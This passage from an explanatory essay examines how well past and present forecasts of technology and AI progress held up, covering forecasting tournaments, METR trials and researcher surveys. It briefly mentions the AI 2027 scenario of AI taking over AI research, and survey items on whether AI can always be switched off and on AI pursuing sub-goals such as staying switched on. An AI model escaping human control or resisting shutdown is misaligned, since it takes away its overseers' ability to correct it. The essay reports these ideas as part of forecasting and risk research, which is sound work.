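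Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just left Germany, read about the speech in London and was still thinking about it when he stopped at a traffic light. (He told the story twice, with slightly different details, according to the BBC's *A Point of View*.) Nuclei repel protons, because both carry a positive charge, but not neutrons, which Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick had discovered the year before. Szilard realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each split could cause two more. After 80 doublings, about $10^{24}$ atoms would have split, roughly the number in a pound of uranium. The experimenter would no longer have to spend energy on particles that missed.

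Szilard didn't know of any such element. He first suspected beryllium, partly because the published mass of helium was wrong. He patented the idea in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence that neutrons split uranium, and Enrico Fermi's team started a chain reaction four years later. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts that Fermi's first response to the idea was "Nuts!", by which he meant a probability of 10%. He thought a chain reaction was unlikely but possible, so he could still investigate it.

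Historians disagree about what Rutherford really thought. John Jenkin argues that he saw a terrible weapon coming and deliberately played down the prospect to delay it. Some evidence supports this. In 1916 Rutherford said he hoped nobody would release the atom's energy until people had learned to live in peace, and around 1930 he suggested to a senior defence official, Maurice Hankey, that nuclear research might one day matter to the country's defence. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also stresses how well he understood the energy in the nucleus and how much he feared its release.

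Badash and colleagues think that wild newspaper stories had probably irritated Rutherford, and they say it is difficult to tell whether his remark to Hankey was more than idle chatter. Other evidence they report seems to count against deliberate deception. Rutherford privately told an old friend that he slept soundly because atomic disintegration, if feasible, should have happened long ago on a planet this old. (A uranium deposit in Gabon had in fact run as a natural reactor about two billion years ago, but nobody discovered this until 1972.) In a public lecture in January 1936, he also said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if only someone could produce them cheaply in quantity. He would hardly have said this in public if he were trying to hide the route to a bomb.

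The lecture also weakens Clarke's verdict. Clarke lists Rutherford under failures of imagination for not considering that someone might discover a reaction that gave out more energy than it took to start, but by 1936 Rutherford was considering something close to that. Clarke's label fits if Rutherford said "ever" in 1933. If he said "with our present knowledge", he made no mistake, and Europhysics News (2011) describes the remark as true of single reactions. The physicist Lev Landau put the matter better in 1934, when he said that getting atomic energy with charged particles looked like fiction, but that if somebody found a reaction started by neutrons that released more neutrons, "one is all set".

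### Ten years to a chess champion

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important mathematical theorem, and write music that critics valued. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. He and his colleague Allen Newell published the predictions in 1958.

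Simon was right that a computer could beat the world chess champion, but it happened in 1997, thirty years after his deadline. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years, although a person had thought of the conjecture. Most theories in psychology still don't take the form of programs.

Simon might have been more cautious had he done a rough calculation. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side means considering $35^6$, or about 1.8 billion, sequences. Alex Bernstein's 1957 program for an IBM computer took about eight minutes to examine some 2,400. At that rate, one move would have taken nearly twelve years. Simon expected rules of thumb to remove the need for most of this search, but Newell had written in 1955 that the mechanisms proposed for chess were too complicated for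 anyone to predict whether they would work. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked these claims in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for RAND, a research institute in California. According to Brey (2001), RAND had hired him to assess its AI work, which Newell and Simon led, and released the report over their objections. The report described a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty. Newell and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting good translations. A geometry program's developer had wrongly predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems about numbers by 1963.

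Dreyfus thought these failures all occurred because the programs of the time had to search through possibilities or follow explicit rules. A good chess player, by contrast, notices that something on one side of the board looks weak without first listing every possibility, and a reader ignores most of a sentence's possible meanings. He concluded that significant progress in such areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known example.

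Dreyfus's conclusion failed first on chess, when he lost to Richard Greenblatt's program Mac Hack VI in 1967. The game proves less than people claim, since Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur (*The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated*, 2017). The New York Review of Books found the program's loss to the child even less interesting than Dreyfus's loss to the program.

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, made a more serious criticism in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He complained that Dreyfus, when he could not imagine how one algorithm would do a job, concluded that none could. Papert also objected that Dreyfus treated technical problems that Newell and Simon had reported in particular programs as obstacles for every program. On chess, Papert said, Dreyfus asked only whether computers could play, and never how well a machine with a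 thousand or a million times the capacity might play. Deep Blue settled that point in Papert's favour, because it won largely by searching, the method that Dreyfus thought could not succeed.

Papert was also too sure of himself. He said that Dreyfus was mistaking a maturing science for a stalled one. Yet programs built from explicit rules never acquired ordinary common sense, a failure Dreyfus later described in *Why Symbolic AI Failed* (1998). Dreyfus's doubts about the methods of his day have held up well, but he was wrong to extend them to digital computers in general. Neural networks run on ordinary digital chips, though a defender could say that they are the brain-like systems he was asking for.

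Dreyfus does not really fit either of Clarke's classes. He had most of the available facts about the programs and drew a sound conclusion about their methods, but then extended it to methods that nobody had tried.

### Radiologists and driverless cars

In autumn 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared the Turing Award with LeCun, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

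Ten years later, hospitals are still training radiologists, and several countries are short of them. Hinton was partly right about reading images. In the MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women in Sweden, an AI system sorted mammograms by risk so that one radiologist instead of two could read most of them. The radiologists found 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

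That defence works for his forecast but not for his advice. "Stop training radiologists" follows only if reading images is nearly the whole job. Radiologists also choose which scan to do, carry out procedures, discuss cases with other doctors and take responsibility for mistakes. Hinton knew a great deal about neural networks but apparently much less about radiology, just as Newcomb knew mechanics but not how wings work. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so a country that had taken his advice would have begun to run short of new ones in about 2021.

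The promises about self-driving cars came from the companies building them. In 2016 Ford said it would have cars without steering wheels in ride-hailing services by 2021, and Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis by 2020. None of these predictions came true on time, and in 2022 Ford stopped funding Argo AI, which was developing its driving system.

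In 2026 Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat, so anyone who said in 2016 that driverless taxis would never work was wrong. Sceptics who said only that they wouldn't be on the roads by 2020 were right nearly everywhere. The main exception was the suburbs of Phoenix, where Waymo opened its service to the public in October 2020. Waymo's cars still keep to areas where the company has prepared and tested them, and no company sells a car that can drive itself on every road.

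Unlike Rutherford, the companies weren't missing a scientific discovery. Most driving is routine, so a car can give an impressive demonstration years before it can handle the rare situations that determine whether it is safe. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND had calculated by early 2016 that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Later that year, anybody promising a date could have looked this up. The counterpart to what Clarke called a failure of nerve is having the relevant facts and refusing to accept the delay they imply.

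### Clarke's own forecasts

Clarke's own forecasts are a fair test of his advice to follow technical trends to their logical conclusion. The Space Review's *The perils of spaceflight prediction* describes a 1963 BBC interview in which he expected people to fly round the Moon in "possibly five years, certainly in ten", and Apollo 8 did so in five. He thought an American Moon landing before 1970 very unlikely, but it happened in July 1969. He also expected a crew to orbit Mars within 20 years, a landing there by about 1988 and perhaps a base before 2000, but nobody has yet been to Mars.

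So he was slightly too pessimistic about the near future and far too optimistic after that. The Space Review points out that in 1963 spaceflight was advancing faster than even its supporters had expected, and that predicting a Mars landing in the 1980s seemed almost cautious. That pace depended on a race with the Soviet Union and on a Moon programme that cost $10 million a day, and funding fell once the Americans had won.

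Clarke wrote in 1962 that anything theoretically possible will be achieved "if it is desired greatly enough". This condition makes the claim almost impossible to disprove, because if people don't reach Mars, one can always say they didn't want to enough. It also makes the claim useless for predicting when something will be achieved, unless the forecaster can predict how much people will want it.

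### Missing successes

A collection of failed predictions can't show how often experts are wrong. Suppose that experts have confidently dismissed 1,000 inventions. A writer could fill the same chapter with the 20 most embarrassing dismissals whether 50 or 500 of them turned out wrong. Clarke claimed in his First Law that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, he is "very probably wrong", but Clarke counted only the failures, not the proportion of such judgments that failed.

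Correct dismissals are hard to collect because nothing happens to remind people of them. Newcomb's article contains two. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky, and supporters of the expedition ridiculed the scientists who called the idea absurd. The other example is constructing a square equal in area to a given circle with ruler and compasses, which mathematicians had by then proved impossible. Newcomb was also right that "we have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is a bad argument, though he applied this warning to the wrong case. Dreyfus said in 1998 that machines were highly unlikely to meet Turing's forecast of convincing conversation by 2000. They didn't meet it, but hardly anyone cites Dreyfus for having said so.

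Anyone compiling failed predictions also has to decide what counts as a failure. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, said in December 1945 that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket was impossible "for many years". Clarke presents this as part of the greatest failure of nerve in history. But the Soviet Union first flew a missile with that range in 1957, and Bush might reasonably have considered twelve years to be "many years".

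Lists of broken promises have the same fault, since they leave out the promises that were kept. President Kennedy's 1961 promise to put a man on the Moon within the decade seldom appears alongside failed promises about robotaxis, because it was kept. A case can still show that a certain mistake is possible, or give readers something to check for in a new argument. Estimating a failure rate requires gathering predictions without first looking at how they turned out.

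### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a database of 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and the dates varied widely. The most common prediction put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when it was made. They also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and from predictions whose dates had already passed.

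Armstrong and Sotala's result about experts rested on a spreadsheet error, though people often cited it as evidence that knowing the field doesn't help. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, reported in 2016 that the public data had no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, in which "expert authority" was one possible answer. An expert who used a model would have counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on an expert's opinion could have counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

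When AI Impacts sorted the predictors by occupation, people working specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, and futurists were about as optimistic as the AGI group. People outside these groups tended to give later dates than the AI researchers did. This doesn't show who was more accurate, because most of the dates still lay in the future. It also may not show that working on AGI makes people optimistic, since optimists are more likely to choose that work.

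The database is also poorly suited to judging dismissals. It contains only statements people chose to make in public, and someone who expects AGI in 20 years has more reason to publish than someone who expects little to happen. A prediction of AGI by 2000 had failed once that date passed, but there is no date on which anyone could confirm that AGI will never arrive. Armstrong and Sotala also studied some famous predictions individually with Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, and their *AI prediction case study 2* examines Dreyfus. This approach can show whether an argument was good, but the results again depend on how the cases were chosen.

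## How well forecasters predicted AI progress

Forecasting tournaments avoid selection bias, the main problem with collections of famous mistakes, because the organisers fix the questions and the rules for settling them in advance, and nobody can quietly drop a forecast that turns out badly. In several contests since 2021, AI systems improved faster on tests than most forecasters expected, and people who knew the field usually made smaller errors than generalists. Some forecasts of AI's practical effects were too high and others were too low.

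### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of its 169 participants were domain experts in subjects such as AI, climate change or nuclear weapons. The others were superforecasters, mostly generalists with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Participants made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out.

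By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what AI systems then achieved:

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
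| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A simple way to compare two forecasters is to divide the probability one gave to what happened by the probability the other gave. For the Olympiad, the experts' 8.6% divided by the other group's 2.3% is about 3.7, so the result favours the experts by 3.7 to 1. Someone who had been 50% confident that the experts understood AI better than the other group should now be 79% confident.

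If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios:

$$\frac{21.4}{9.3}\times\frac{25}{7.2}\times\frac{43.5}{20.1}\times\frac{8.6}{2.3}\approx 65$$

That would be overwhelming, but the outcomes are not independent, because language models got better at reasoning and this improved all four results. If an AI system could never win gold unless the other three things had also happened, the chance of all four would equal the chance of gold alone, and the ratio would be 3.7 again. The true ratio is between 3.7 and 65, probably closer to 3.7.

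Both groups still did badly. A forecaster who had given the Olympiad result a 50% chance would have assigned it about 6 times the probability the experts did and about 22 times the probability the superforecasters did. But neither group had ruled it out. A forecaster who had put it at 0.1% would have done worse than both, since the superforecasters' probability was 23 times as high and the experts' was 86 times as high.

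The gold medal also owed something to luck. The Olympiad sets six problems, usually two easy, two medium and two hard. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the 2025 exam had only one hard problem, which was exceptionally hard. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved the other five, which gave them 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. They might have missed it on a more typical exam, though the threshold might also have been lower. A different set of problems could therefore have proved right the forecasters who said "not by 2025", but not those who said "not for decades".

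### Hydrogen and trend lines

Across all 38 questions, the experts were not clearly more accurate than the other groups of participants. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

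In both fields, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI, which progressed quickly, and less accurate about green technology, which didn't. The AI experts may have understood something that the generalists missed, or they may just have been optimistic about their own subject at a time when it was progressing quickly. We can't tell which explanation is right from four related outcomes.

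Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have been terrible at forecasting the AI tests, so it must have done well on other questions.

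Knowledge did help. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. People with no training in AI or forecasting therefore have little reason to trust their unaided hunches about AI progress, whether they expect advanced AI next year or never.

### Seven per cent to fifty

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, had seen forecasters make a similar mistake a year before the tournament. In August 2021 he paid Hypermind, a platform that rewards accurate predictions, for forecasts of AI performance on several tests. At the time, the best system solved about 7% of the problems in one of them, MATH. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

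The forecasters expected the best score on the MATH dataset to be 12.7% by 30 June 2022. It was 50.3%, achieved by Google's Minerva model, whose results came out that day. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025. By January 2025 the best score was 94.8%, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). But progress was slightly slower than forecast on a test of recognising images altered to fool the system, where the best model scored 66.6% in 2022 against a forecast of 70.4%.

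Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both well within the range he had considered likely. He ranked the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, first and himself a close second, followed by the AI experts from the 2022 tournament, its superforecasters, and the Hypermind forecasters.

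The ranking is tentative because it covers only two tests and Steinhardt was judging a contest he had entered. The tournament had asked about 2024, which had not yet arrived, so he used the latest Metaculus forecast in place of results. The later scores, though, put experts and superforecasters in the same order as he did.

Steinhardt also found a likely reason for some of the gap. In the tournament's opening round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Minerva had already reached 50% at around the time they were answering. He thinks they missed this result, perhaps for lack of time, and that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about it. If so, the experts benefited from knowing a recent result that anyone could have looked up, which didn't require a deep understanding of neural networks.

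Steinhardt also changed his mind about experts. A year earlier he had thought they were worse forecasters than the generalists, but he was judging them by hallway conversations. They did much better when they had to write down probabilities with a little money at stake. Most public dismissals of AI, like those hallway conversations, come without a number, a date or a penalty for being wrong.

Forecasters may have started underestimating AI progress only recently. Open Philanthropy (2023) mentions an analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus that had been resolved by July 2021. The analysis found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

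### The expert panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry and superforecasters, along with members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. The experts also disagreed widely. Their disagreement accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

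Some of the panel's forecasts proved wrong almost immediately. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

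A reader noted in a comment on that post that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added two to the total solved by AI systems. With so few problems, a model that scored 33% could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The forecast for 2030 was still poor, but the size of the error is very uncertain.

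The panel also forecast METR's time horizons, which are based on more tasks. When the institute asked in April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

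The groups differed much more about when the horizon would reach eight hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings, or roughly ten months if horizons double every four months. The experts in effect predicted that the trend would slow sharply, and the public that it would nearly stop. The trend may still slow, but reports in November 2026 that models had finished week-long tasks in METR's new suite make the public's date look very late.

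Superforecasters were more doubtful than the experts in 2022, but by 2026 they were slightly ahead of them on this question. They had also revised their views more. The institute asked panelists twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. A careful sceptic should revise forecasts as results come in, and the superforecasters did so, even if they began too low.

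### Were the superforecasters "bullish"?

People publicly disagreed about what the panel's answers to one question meant. The question concerned ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems' forecasts with a set that superforecasters made in 2024. In February 2026 the institute reported that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' set by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Its summary called superforecasters "the most bullish group".

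*What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the summary left out the reasons given in the full report. Many superforecasters expected an early win for AI because of how the test worked. The human forecasts dated from 2024, many questions were about subjects such as weather and share prices (where access to data matters more than judgement), and developers could keep entering systems until one got lucky. A forecaster can therefore expect AI to pass a test soon and still think that passing it will mean little.

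That complaint about the summary is fair, and it applies to forecasts of any benchmark. But Good Judgment also stressed that superforecasters were still well ahead on questions taken from prediction markets, which require more judgement. By July an AI system had overtaken their median on those questions too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* says several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. It adds that the comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age, and that the results are more consistent with a tie than a win.

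In November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* went further and said that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on standard questions. About a year earlier, researchers had found AI systems much weaker on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. The experts consulted thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions. Even a tie in 2026 is much earlier than the median member of any of the three groups seems to have expected.

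### Enthusiasts' forecasts

People who expect rapid progress have done rather well on tests. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people, most of them recruited through an AI newsletter and social media, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecasts and the results:

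| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

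The revenue forecast is the most surprising, because sceptics often say that AI does well on tests but earns little in practice. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. Even with the correct figure, the growth rates many respondents expected would have given at most about $19 billion. However, revenue measures what customers will pay, not how much work the systems did well.

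In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were generally a little too optimistic. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, but he says his own numbers for 2026 were still too low. His rule for company leaders is that whatever they promise in six months will take six to 18. By that rule, a promise can take three times as long as stated, which is more than a little late, but it is still met.

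### The developers who thought they were faster

The clearest case of people expecting too much of AI comes from a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Economics specialists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning specialists predicted 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

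The specialists' error was at least as large as those in the 2022 tournament, but in the opposite direction. However, the trial measured AI's effect on productivity, which depended only partly on the models' capability. The programmers knew their projects extremely well, and they spent time writing instructions and checking the models' output. The result is good evidence against relying on people's impressions of how much AI helps them, but not good evidence that AI could not write software.

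METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new programmers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any job that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks AI would have helped with most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. It also could not time people properly when they ran several AI agents at once.

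METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that recent models cause "material acceleration", but METR's fuller account calls the data only very weak evidence of how large it is. The 19% slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025, not to AI in general, and these trials don't support the claim that AI has since doubled programmers' speed.

### *AI 2027* against 2025

In April 2025 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story, not quite a forecast, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, explains that the group accepted a lower chance of being right in exchange for more detail, though the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

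In early 2026, the AI Futures Project checked its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development predicted to take a year would take about 18 months.

Results varied widely around the average. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. For METR's 80% horizon, the grade depends on which prediction is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecast's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published curve, which contained an error. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%, largely because nearly half of them concern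 computing power, which grew mostly as expected.

The forecasters deserve credit for making predictions definite enough to fail and then publishing the failures, although an outside judge would have been better. They also graded the undramatic part of their forecast. A steady improvement in coding tools in 2025 is weak evidence about whether AI research will accelerate out of control in 2027.

They have since pushed their dates later, during 2025, and then brought them forward in November 2026 after a new METR report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks they were right to shorten their timelines but that most of the evidence had been available for months. He puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at slightly under 50%.

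### From test scores to AGI

The forecasts in these contests were about how AI would do on particular tests by particular dates, so the results don't settle whether there are things AI will never do. A forecaster can also predict test results well and still be wrong about AGI. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-run risks. Among the 421 forecasters of 2025, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

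Two people can agree that a model will score 80% on a programming test next year while disagreeing about how much of a programmer's job the test covers. The scores will be consistent with both views. To find out who is right, they have to forecast something outside the test, such as how often a model completes a real project without help.

The median forecaster on the expert panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and, if so, expected it in 2050. To count as AGI, a system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The panel has a record of underestimating AI test scores, which is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late. That record doesn't show how much too late, because the experts may be right that the last occupations AI masters will be far harder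 than any test so far.

The wording also matters because the question is about what panelists will agree on. Critics of an earlier panel question complained that the Forecasting Research Institute had misreported a prediction about other people's judgements. According to the comments on the institute's post *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected both its report and the post.

The 2022 tournament has one AGI question that will close in 2030, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a well-known book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1, which is hardly any evidence.

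## What surveys and experiments show about who dismisses AI and why

Surveys give mixed results on whether the people who know most about AI expect the most of it. The results depend on the kind of knowledge tested and on what people are asked to predict. We would expect a clear link if, as people who expect AGI often say, anyone who doubts it can't have looked into the subject.

### Knowing the vocabulary

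*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the most direct attempt to link doubt with ignorance. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. They rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning, such as "logistic regression", and four from AI safety, the study of how to stop advanced AI from doing harm. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

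The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with the safety terms. One of these terms, "scalable oversight", means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the people who knew it fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Most respondents knew little of this vocabulary, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. (The paper's abstract says only 21% had heard of it, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or well.) Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

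The link is weak, though. The correlation between familiarity with "instrumental convergence" and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The 15% who knew about scalable oversight and trusted the off switch were three or four people.

It also isn't clear whether knowing AI safety terms leads people to worry or the reverse. People who worry about AI read about it and learn the terms, while people who think the worry is silly have little reason to. A survey would probably find that people who know what a "trine" is believe in astrology more than people who don't, and nobody would conclude that doubt about astrology comes from ignorance. AI safety may be much better founded than astrology, but a vocabulary test can't show that. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with the machine-learning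 terms, so a sceptic could argue, with about as much support, that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work.

Most of the nine statements were about risk or priorities, not about what AI will be able to do. These four show the difference, with the average agreement of each group:

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
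| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Only the statement about existing methods is plainly about capability. The survey defined AGI as systems better at science and engineering than the best human scientists. Safety researchers agreed with the statement much more than the other groups did, but there seem to have been only seven of them, since all nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh. If one of the seven had answered 1 instead of 5, their average would have fallen by 0.57, about half the gap between them and the academics. Most of them came through a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, which also supported the survey. People who think AGI is impossible rarely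 apply for such a fellowship, so the answers may reflect who applies rather than what fellows learned there.

"Dismissive" would poorly describe some of the doubters. Since 43% of respondents thought that people overstate catastrophic risks and 77% thought that researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have thought both.

### Doubting the method without doubting the goal

Only 27% of Field's respondents thought existing methods could produce AGI, and larger surveys have found similar doubt. The best known is by a panel on the future of the field run by the AAAI, a scientific society for AI research (AAAI, 2025). It surveyed 475 people, of whom 67% were in universities, 19% were in companies, and about a fifth were students. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% said that scaling up current approaches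 was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

The question was about a method, so a researcher who expects AGI in ten years but thinks it needs a couple of new ideas would also have answered "unlikely". People sometimes misquote the result as three-quarters of AI researchers saying that AGI isn't coming. The 76% may also not be a share of all 475 respondents, because they could choose which themes to answer. AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* says that only 36% of them, about 170 people, answered the questions on that theme.

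A small survey from October 2026 shows that people can believe AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and still think it is close or already here. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published on AI, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results. Of the respondents, 52.4% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% said current methods might be enough, and 19.4% said they were enough. On timing, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Those three groups make up 66%, so at least 18% of respondents must have held both views. Only four people, 3.9%, said nobody could ever build AGI.

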